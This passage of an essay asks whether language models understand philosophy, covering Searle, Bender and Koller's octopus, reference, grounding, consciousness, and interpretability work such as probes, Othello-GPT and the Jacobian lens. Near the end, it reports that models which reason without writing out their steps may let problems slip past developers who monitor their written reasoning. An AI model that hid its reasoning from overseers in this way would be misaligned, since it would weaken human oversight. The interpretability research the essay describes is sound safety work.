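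None of this shows that the system does understand. Searle objected that the only reason to think so is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. The disagreement is about functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. If functionalism is true, a program with the right organisation could understand; otherwise, understanding might also need some physical ingredient. Searle compared this question to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Biologists can test for what photosynthesis produces, but Searle gave no comparable test for understanding.

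Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, defends Searle's conclusion and holds that computation "cannot understand anything at all". He also wrote that engineers had made almost no progress on machines that apply knowledge from one field to another. That is no longer true, since a single language model can now write software, translate novels and prove theorems. Bishop can still rely on Searle's argument, but no achievement by a machine could count as evidence against that argument.

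Searle denies that programs understand philosophy, but he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. So even if he is right, the room could write excellent philosophy, and readers could learn from its arguments.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make an argument about what a system can learn from text. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding *e* means working out *i*.

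1. A language model learns only by predicting text.
2. Text contains expressions but not what people meant by them.
3. No amount of one half of the pairs is enough to work out the other half.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which doesn't know what a coconut is, can only send "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and it answered, "You're not going to get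 away with this!"

Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argued that because people always have new things to say, the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But newer language models reply suitably to messages that nobody has sent before, and they give sensible advice about bears. A defender of their argument can say that the models have read enough about bears and sticks to give the right advice without knowing what a bear is. If so, the octopus's failure was not a good illustration of what it lacked. Bender and Koller reasoned similarly about translation, writing that if programs trained only on text learned to translate accurately, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

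Post-training also makes the first premise false of current models. Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't cover systems whose training data includes more than form. They accept photographs as a source of grounding, and even the tests programmers write to check that code gives the right output. Developers now train models on images and let them run code and see the results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that a model can act by predicting text when other software carries out its requests and returns the results. In one example, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. This shows that tools improve the answers, but it doesn't show that the model understands what a gene is. Still, an octopus that was told each time its catapult design failed would be much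 better placed to learn what "rope" means.

Searle would not accept this reply. He considered a robot with a camera and argued that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. So images and tools weaken Bender and Koller's argument but not Searle's.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that feedback matters more than sensory input. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people who rate a model's answers reward factual accuracy, so training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, and a model could acquire them without images or a body. The argument depends on whether raters check the facts or just reward a confident tone, and only experiments on the networks' internals can show whether such states exist.

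### Borrowed words

People also wrote the training text about real things, so it is more than a set of shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the example of Luke, who has just read that the mathematician Peano proved arithmetic incomplete and texts this to a friend. Gödel proved that, so the message is false, but Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, even though his only real belief about the man is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would not refer to anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and the ants do not.

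According to externalism, a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, what a word refers to depends largely on the word's history and on other speakers, not on what the person using it knows. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm". Mandelkern and Linzen apply this theory to language models, arguing that a model's words may refer in the same way because they come from the same community of speakers.

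*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so externalism doesn't remove the need for intentions. Luke at least intends to use the name as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have an intention as simple as a young child's. Others try to do without intentions. Steffen Koch argues that developers build models to continue existing usage, and that this design takes the place of an intention. Jessica Pepp thinks that merely repeating a name can pass it on. But models also seem to invent names, for instance for parts of pictures they draw with typed characters, and a new name has no earlier use to continue or repeat.

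Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference requires much less than understanding. Luke refers to Peano despite knowing almost nothing about him. A model could likewise refer to Kant without understanding what follows from anything he said. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that externalism explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but leaves too much else undescribed.

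The theory of inferential role fills part of this gap. On this theory, a concept's meaning lies in its connections with other concepts, including what follows from it and what counts against it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no clear object to point to. People show how they connect such words whenever they write, so a model could learn the connections from text, without seeing or touching anything. For example, someone who grasps the concept of knowledge will agree that nobody can know something false, and will hesitate to say that a man knows the time if he happens to get it right from a stopped clock.

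Millière and Buckner set out several problems with the theory. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, changing one belief might change the meaning of every word a person uses. Ned Block's version of the theory also counts links to perception and action as part of a concept's role, and a model trained only on text lacks these. Most importantly for philosophy, a model might learn which claims tend to go together without treating any of them as a reason for another. Grok seems to have done this with the changed Newcomb problem, when it recommended taking one box right after calculating that taking two paid more.

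### What a body adds

Others argue that understanding requires a body. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, discusses a simple version of this argument: thought requires senses, language models have no senses, and therefore language models don't think. He challenges the first premise by asking whether a being that had never sensed or pictured anything could think. He suspects that a human born without any senses would never learn to think. But the premise has to hold for every possible thinker, and it seems possible for an AI system with no senses to think about arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes.

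A critic could say that we only seem to be able to imagine thinking without sensing, and that scientists may discover that thinking by its nature involves sensing, as they discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers answers that current science offers no good candidate for such a discovery. The evidence suggests that some human concepts, such as red, depend on the senses, but others, such as two, do not. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks all human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that an AI system's concepts might not.

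If Chalmers is right, the lack of a body matters more in some parts of philosophy than in others. It should matter least in logic, decision theory, and much of metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, which are largely about how claims and concepts relate to one another. Bender and Koller's argument is also weakest in these areas, because they accept that people can talk about purely hypothetical worlds. The boxes in Newcomb's problem are hypothetical, so a philosopher and a language model both have only the description to work from.

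However, the abstract words philosophers use are partly tied to bodily experience. Studies have found that when people list the properties of abstract nouns, they include many physical, social and emotional features. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) later repeated two property-listing experiments with 21 language models and found a large, consistent gap between people and models in how they grounded abstract concepts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn a good deal about emotion from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor.

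Differences between a model's associations with a word and a person's could affect thought experiments, where philosophers rely on their immediate reactions to a case. If a model associates "harm" or "freedom" with different things than people do, its response might differ from theirs even if its logic is perfect. But different associations don't show that the model has misunderstood the word, since people's associations also differ from one another.

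### Value, beauty and obligation

The argument from feeling is more specific.

1. To grasp that something is good, beautiful or obligatory, one has to be able to care about it.
2. Caring requires feelings, or at least having something at stake.
3. Language models have no feelings and nothing at stake.
4. So they can use the words for value, beauty and obligation but can't grasp what they mean.

How models run gives some support to the claim that they have nothing at stake. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a computer can pause for any length of time between two words of an answer without changing the answer. A cook can't pause like that, because the pan would boil over. In their introduction to a 2025 journal issue on language models, Durt and Krämer summarise Durt's view that the models rearrange patterns in text without the lived experience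 that gives words their meaning for people.

But philosophers have long disputed whether we have to care about something to grasp its value. David Hume thought that moral judgements come from feeling. Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could show people their duties, and that these duties bind any rational being, whatever it feels. If Kant was right, a model's lack of feeling would not stop it from understanding obligation. Critics who rely on this argument therefore have to show that Kant was wrong, which knowing more about computers won't help them do.

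Even if Hume was right, a lot of moral philosophy is working out what a principle implies and whether someone's views are consistent. Durt and Krämer describe a study in which Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały tested seven language models on theories of justice, including how well they could apply the theories. One model showed sophisticated comprehension, while others gave confused or generic answers. None of the seven had a body or a stake in justice, so neither can explain why the good model did better than the bad ones. The study shows that the good model had a grasp of the theories, but it doesn't show that the model grasped why justice matters.

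Feeling may matter more when someone has to decide how much weight to give a reason. Two people can agree on everything that follows from a patient being in agony and still disagree about how bad the agony is. If only one of them has been through it, that person has evidence the other lacks. A model without feelings would have to rely on what people say about agony, as most of us do about the worst kinds of pain.

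The argument is stronger for beauty. The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that people have to experience a work of art before they can judge it. If so, a model that reads only text can repeat what critics say about a painting but can't judge it. On his view, a model that processes images can judge the painting only if processing an image counts as experiencing it. But a model may not need such experience to discuss whether beauty depends on the observer.

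### Knowing about consciousness

Questions about consciousness are the hardest case for defenders of language models. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If a language model has no conscious experience, it lacks even the knowledge of what grey looks like, which Mary had before she left the room.

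Still, Mary could give excellent lectures about colour before she left the room. A model could likewise know many truths about consciousness, for example that orange looks more like red than like blue, or that pain makes people pull away. *The Grounding Gap* cites evidence that models can recover part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference, a model that writes about pain may be writing about real pain, just as a person blind from birth can talk about red.

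A system without experience would have trouble with claims that people accept because of their own experience. One argument against functionalism starts from the claim that a full account of what pain does would leave out how it feels. People can consider whether this seems true by thinking about a pain they have had. The system could check whether the conclusion follows, but it would have to take the claim itself on trust. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, thought that people are mistaken about this and that the account would leave nothing out. If Dennett was right, the system would be missing much less.

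This matters only if language models are not conscious. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current models probably aren't. Some of them think consciousness requires a living body, while others think it requires features such as internal feedback loops, which engineers could add. Shanahan doubts that there is a hidden fact to discover about whether a model is conscious. In his view, people learned to use the word "conscious" for creatures they share a world with, and society has to work out whether to extend it to machines.

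The public is more willing to attribute consciousness to language models, and in one survey 67% of American adults attributed at least some to ChatGPT. Asking a model whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because its training text is full of people's descriptions of their experiences, and a model with no experience could learn to write similar descriptions.

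## What is represented inside a trained network?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on whether language models have internal states that track the world. Researchers can study internal states more directly in a network than in a person, because they can record every number the network computes and change any of them. The hard part is working out what the numbers represent.

### Churchland's maps

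Paul Churchland began to work out an answer in the 1980s. If a layer has 500 units, it produces 500 activations for each input, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Training moves the points until those for inputs that call for similar outputs lie close together. Churchland thought of the result as a map of similarities and differences, and he thought of a concept as a region of the map where many points lie close together.

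In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA, Matthew Brown gives the example of a network that learns to classify faces as male or female and forms a region for each. Typical faces lie near the middle of a region and ambiguous ones near the border. Even a blurred or incomplete photograph may produce a point in the right region.

Brown, who did his doctorate under Churchland, complained in April 2026 that people who write about language models ignore this work. He thinks it undermines the common claim that language models have no model of the world. If Churchland was right, the map is such a model, and reasoning is turning one set of activations into another. But a network with random weights also does that, and nobody thinks it is reasoning. Brown also thinks the technical advances since Churchland's main works make little philosophical difference. *Philosophy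 of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) argues instead that newer networks have overcome many limits of the older ones, and that this bears directly on the old debates.

Researchers still use a version of Churchland's picture, although they often look for directions in the space instead of regions. They can also test whether a direction represents what they think it does.

### Probes and interventions

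A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some feature in a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running to see whether its output changes.

Suppose a language model has a layer of only two units. Their activations are (2, 1) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (−2, −1) after "The key to the cabinets". Researchers train a probe to tell plural subjects from singular ones, and training produces the direction (0.6, 0.8). To get the probe's readout, we multiply each activation by the matching number and add the results. A positive readout means the subject is plural. The first phrase gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the second gives −2.

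This proves that the layer carries information about whether the subject is plural, but not that the model uses the information in the way the probe does. The direction (0.8, −0.6) also separates the two sentences, with readouts of 1 and −1, and the model's verb might depend only on that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

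We can test whether the model uses the probe's direction by intervening. Subtracting four times that direction from (2, 1) gives (−0.4, −2.2), and the readout falls from 2 to −2. The arithmetic guarantees that fall, so the test is whether the model's verb changes. If the model now writes "is" instead of "are", the shift was enough to change its choice. If the later layers use (0.8, −0.6), their readout is still 0.8 × (−0.4) − 0.6 × (−2.2) = 1, and the model goes on writing "are".

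A change of verb still leaves some doubt. The new point is some distance from both points that real sentences produced, so the model may be doing something it never does with ordinary text. The direction might also stand for "the next word is *are*" rather than "the subject is plural". Researchers could check this by testing whether the same shift turns a later "they" into "it". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment of this type, in which erasing information about number made models worse at matching verbs to subjects.

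A probe can also find things that aren't there. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the worry that a complex probe may learn to compute a feature that the network never uses. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues compare the problem to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the positive results expected by chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, and even some causal methods, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers therefore need to run the same analysis on an untrained network and see how much better the trained one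 does.

### Othello-GPT

The experiment that started the modern debate used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

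In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This copy chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

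They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes, which use a single weighted sum for each answer, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on the untrained network, so the low error rate was not due to the probe alone.

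Li and colleagues intervened by changing the activations until the probe gave a different state for one square. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured this way, the network's average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that legal play could never produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned what to do on those boards by memorising games.

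*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so a probe for colour has to combine a disc's owner with whose turn it is, which no single weighted sum can do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also change a disc's owner by adding the matching direction to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

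Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board, but they had tested for the wrong categories. A failed search for "consequentialism" might likewise show only that a network sorts moral theories in some other way.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples.

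So predicting the next token can produce an internal model of what generates the tokens. Li and colleagues presented this as evidence against the view that such training yields only surface statistics, and they listed Bender and Koller among those who doubt that it can yield more. Bender and Koller could reply that the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas ordinary text doesn't determine the facts it describes. The internal model is also less tidy than it first appears. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. They also know of no evidence that it uses its model of the board to plan ahead.

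### When a state counts as a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for saying that a network represents a feature. The activations must carry information about the feature, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the feature. Researchers test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions.

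Testing whether a model has misrepresented something takes both a probe and a change to its activations. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether the probe gives "plural" for that sentence. If it does, they shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the model now picks the right verb. If so, the mistake probably arose because the model misrepresented the subject. If the probe gives "singular" from the start, the model had the right information but didn't use it. Researchers could also test whether Grok's activations represented the wrong payoffs when it answered the changed Newcomb problem, or represented the right ones that it then didn't use.

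*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticizes two of Harding's choices. It argues that misrepresentation doesn't belong among the criteria because it explains nothing by itself, and that tying each representation to a particular task makes the claims less general and so less useful as explanations. The objection about tasks matters more for philosophy, because philosophical understanding has to carry over to new cases. A network that represented "valid argument" only when grading logic exercises would have little of that understanding.

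Millière and Buckner add that none of these tests shows what a state is supposed to be about. If a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees, the response might represent flies and be mistaken about the bees, or it might represent "fly or bee" and be correct each time. Many philosophers settle this by asking what the response was selected for. By this standard, a state in Othello-GPT has the function of tracking a disc because training selected it for reducing the network's errors by tracking that disc.

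*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) attributes much of the confusion to the use of "representation" in two senses. In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that affects what the system does. In the relational sense, a model represents something by resembling or corresponding to it, as a scale model represents a bridge. Duede thinks networks obviously have representations in the functional sense, and asks how closely their parts correspond to parts of the world.

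Duede compares two scientific models. One is a simple regression equation that predicts a person's weight from height and age, and nearly every term in it stands for something we can identify. The other, used by physicists, models a flowing liquid as particles that jump between points on a grid at fixed time steps. Real liquids have no grid, but the model can still predict how they flow overall. He argues that we have no good reason to think networks in general are like the regression. They may be more like the grid model, with accurate outputs but inner parts that correspond to nothing in particular.

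Othello-GPT is at least a partial exception, since it has a direction for the state of each square. But researchers could discover this only because they already knew what an Othello board looks like. There is no agreed description of justice or free will to compare a network with. Researchers could still check whether a network's states match the structure of a particular theory of justice. A match would show that the network represents the theory, whether or not the theory is true.

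### Beliefs and propositions

People not only represent philosophical claims but also believe some and reject others. To find out how confident a person is in a claim, an experimenter can ask for a number x between 0 and 1 and pay $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents by answering 0.7, but only 70 cents by answering 1, so they do better by answering honestly. A language model can't receive the money and might not care about it, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the network.

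Some researchers look for an internal mark that separates claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and they set four standards for it. Accuracy means that the mark usually matches whether the claim is true. Coherence means that the marks fit together logically, so that a claim and its negation don't both count as true. Uniformity means that one method of reading the mark works across subjects, such as geography and biology. Use means that the mark influences what the model writes. Each standard is a matter of degree.

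Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier probes, which other researchers had designed to detect truth, on negations of the statements used in training. The probes did worse than chance, a failure that their high accuracy on the original statements had hidden. They had apparently learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being the sort of plain positive sentence found on Wikipedia.

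The accuracy standard is hard to apply to philosophy because nobody can check whether a model marks claims about free will correctly. Researchers could train a probe on settled facts and then apply it to "free will exists", relying on uniformity. But the probe might then detect what most of the training text takes for granted rather than what the model treats as true. The probability that a model gives to the word "yes" isn't a reliable substitute either. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street point out that it is a probability about words, and it is unclear how to derive a degree of belief in a claim from it.

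In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers calls for methods that can detect whole propositions in a network. Most probes detect concepts, such as "cat", rather than propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". The difference matters in philosophy because "knowledge requires belief" and "belief requires knowledge" contain the same concepts, but most philosophers accept only the first. A probe that detected only the concepts could not distinguish the two claims.

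Probes can sometimes read propositions. In Othello-GPT, for example, they can detect that there is a black disc on e4. But Chalmers notes that this approach needs a separate probe for each proposition, which is feasible for a board of 64 squares but not for philosophy. He sees more promise in a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that uses the structure of propositions. Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had found that language models mark which attribute belongs to which thing by adding the same tag, a particular list of numbers, to the activations for both. A method that reads these tags can recover new combinations without a new probe for each one. This tagging resembles Smolensky's answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, except that here the network learned the code in training.

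Chalmers also wants to know what attitude a system takes to a proposition. Philosophers often suppose a claim in order to refute it, so finding the claim in a model's activations would not show that the model accepts it.

### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz used findings of this kind to distinguish three levels of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding of a thing when a single internal feature connects the different ways the thing appears, such as the name of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it. It has what they call state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features to represent facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with the discs on its board. It has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a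 mechanism that produces them.

Arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, gives a clear example of the principled kind. Small networks trained on some of the possible sums memorise them at first. If training continues long enough, they develop a method that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, and they start to correctly answer sums that were not in their training data.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that a good mechanism may work alongside cruder ones. Millière and Buckner cite research on syllogisms showing that language models can develop a mechanism for judging whether a conclusion follows, whatever the subject, but that other parts of the network, which store facts about the world, can override it. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it tempting to accept as valid. People make the same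 mistake. A model with both mechanisms has some understanding of validity, but we can't count on the model to use it.

### Looking for philosophical concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens for studying the concepts inside large models. The researchers ran a thousand prompts through a model and measured how a small change in one layer's activations would alter the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. They averaged these effects into a table of numbers. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by this table and apply the model's output step, which gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write at some point, even if it never does.

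When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. But the lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers removed the part of the activations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently and handled many simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. So the model does use these states, at least for some tasks.

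In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens. Their appearance isn't surprising, because the lens detects what a model is ready to say and this model had just learned to say such words. Removing these representations largely undid the improvement, which is better evidence because it indicates that they influence behaviour. It doesn't show that the model grasps why honesty matters or how it might conflict with kindness.

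This research has covered some philosophical concepts, namely truth, logical validity and ethics. But none of the experiments looked for a representation of a philosophical theory, or of how a conclusion depends on its premises. The basic lens is badly suited to finding these because it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes "free will" and "functional decision theory". The researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* from an improved lens that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

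A more direct experiment seems feasible. Researchers could find the activations that represent the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem, change them to represent 50% instead of 99%, and see whether the model switches from taking one box to taking both. If it did so across many wordings and prizes, that would be good evidence that its verdict depends on the reason it gives.

### How much of a network can anyone explain?

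Such an experiment would explain one verdict, but explaining everything a network does is much harder. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). They put a lot of work into one with 432 but failed to reach the same level of understanding. The large language models in this debate have billions of parameters.

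Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

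One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, which makes it more urgent to examine what happens inside them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, we can learn less from their written reasoning about how they reached an answer, whether the question is about mathematics or free will.

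Some researchers, such as Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, are more hopeful about explaining whole networks. Cammarata once shared the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit, because one unit in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues, as a working hypothesis, that most such cases have ordinary causes, such as flaws in the design of early networks, and that researchers can understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights. Hilton's standard is stricter, so the two views may be compatible. Someone could know what every unit in a network responds to and still be unable to explain how the units together produce an objection to Kant.

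## What would count as evidence of philosophical understanding?

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large neural network works, so most of the evidence about whether it understands philosophy has to come from what it writes. To judge that evidence, we need to know what someone who understands philosophy can do that someone who only repeats it can't.

### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills answered this question for ethics in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), where she distinguished knowing why something is wrong from understanding why. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, illustrates the difference with Emily, who has published widely in ethics, and Peter, a first-year student. Emily tells Peter that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Peter has good reason to trust her, so he now knows why plagiarism is wrong.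 But he may have no idea how copying an author's words can be stealing when the author still has them. On Hills's view, he understands why plagiarism is wrong only if he can do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
2. explain why in his own words
3. conclude that plagiarism is wrong from the information that it is stealing
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from the reason that applies there
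5. give the right reason when told that plagiarism is wrong
6. give the right reason when told the conclusion about the similar case

A language model could do much of this by repeating what philosophers have written about plagiarism. Similar cases are harder to answer that way. Suppose a student buys an essay from a willing author and hands it in. Nobody has stolen anything, so theft can't be what makes this wrong. A model that understands the reason should notice this. It could then conclude that the student did nothing wrong, or find another reason, such as that the student deceived the teacher. A model that still calls it stealing has probably just learned that the words "plagiarism" and "stealing" go together. The changed Newcomb problem, which Grok failed, is the same kind of test.

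Hills's list is hard to apply to disputed questions, because nobody can understand why plagiarism is wrong unless it really is wrong. By that standard, a tester would have to solve Newcomb's problem before finding out whether a model understands it. But the tester can instead ask whether the model understands why evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box, since people who would take both boxes can agree on the answer.

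In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. She thinks understanding is a matter of knowing more. On her view, Emily understands plagiarism better than Peter because she can rule out more alternatives and knows, for instance, how plagiarism differs from copyright infringement. Croce objects that Emily could tell Peter all of this and he could still fail to see how the reasons explain the conclusion. On either view, we would test a model by asking it about neighbouring cases, so the disagreement matters less for testing than it might seem. But if Sliwa is right about experience, a model could have all six of the abilities Hills lists and still lack some moral understanding.

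### Good answers without thought

Tim Maudlin's enormous table of replies is a version of a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one person's replies are all sensible. The list would be very long but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

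Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because people thought of every reply in advance. He adds that a person with a perfect memory and no intelligence could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers supplied the lines.

Block argues that a machine's intelligence need not belong to its programmers. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. He objects to performances that only echo someone else's intelligence. In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is just copying each one's moves against the other.

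*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the fault in his machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Even if that is right, a tester sees only a small sample of a system's behaviour.

Language models write sentences that nobody wrote before, so they are not lookup tables, but a model can still be like Jones on a particular question. If it makes a good objection to Kant, its training text may have included a paper with the same objection. Millière and Buckner call this contamination, and they include cases where the training text contains only something similar to the test question. They also warn that a model can exploit shallow patterns that happen to go with the right answers. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, a model could do well without considering the arguments.

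The obvious way to guard against memorisation is to write new questions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) did this for everyday moral problems. On scenarios from published datasets, none of the six models tested did significantly worse than ordinary people at any of five tasks, such as picking out what matters morally. On unpublished scenarios, three of the six did significantly worse at picking out what matters. Memorisation could explain the difference, but the new scenarios also hid the important facts among irrelevant ones, so the task may have been harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need new scenarios written in the style of the published ones.

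Researchers can also control a model's training data. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still matched verbs to subjects correctly when many words separated them, a pattern they can't have copied from the training text. A similar experiment in philosophy would train a model on text that never mentions Newcomb's problem and then present the problem to it. This would be expensive because the model would have to be large enough to do philosophy.

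### Potemkin understanding

Teachers often take a correct definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is reasonable for people but not for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example 1 if it fits the concept under that interpretation and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So a few well-chosen questions can reveal whether a person understands a concept, and the smallest such set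 is called a keystone. Any person whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone agrees with it everywhere. If a model can agree with *f*\* on the keystone and disagree elsewhere, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that the model understands.

To find out how often this happens, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Some of the concepts also matter in philosophy. Strict dominance, for example, means that one choice is better whatever else happens, which is the idea behind taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

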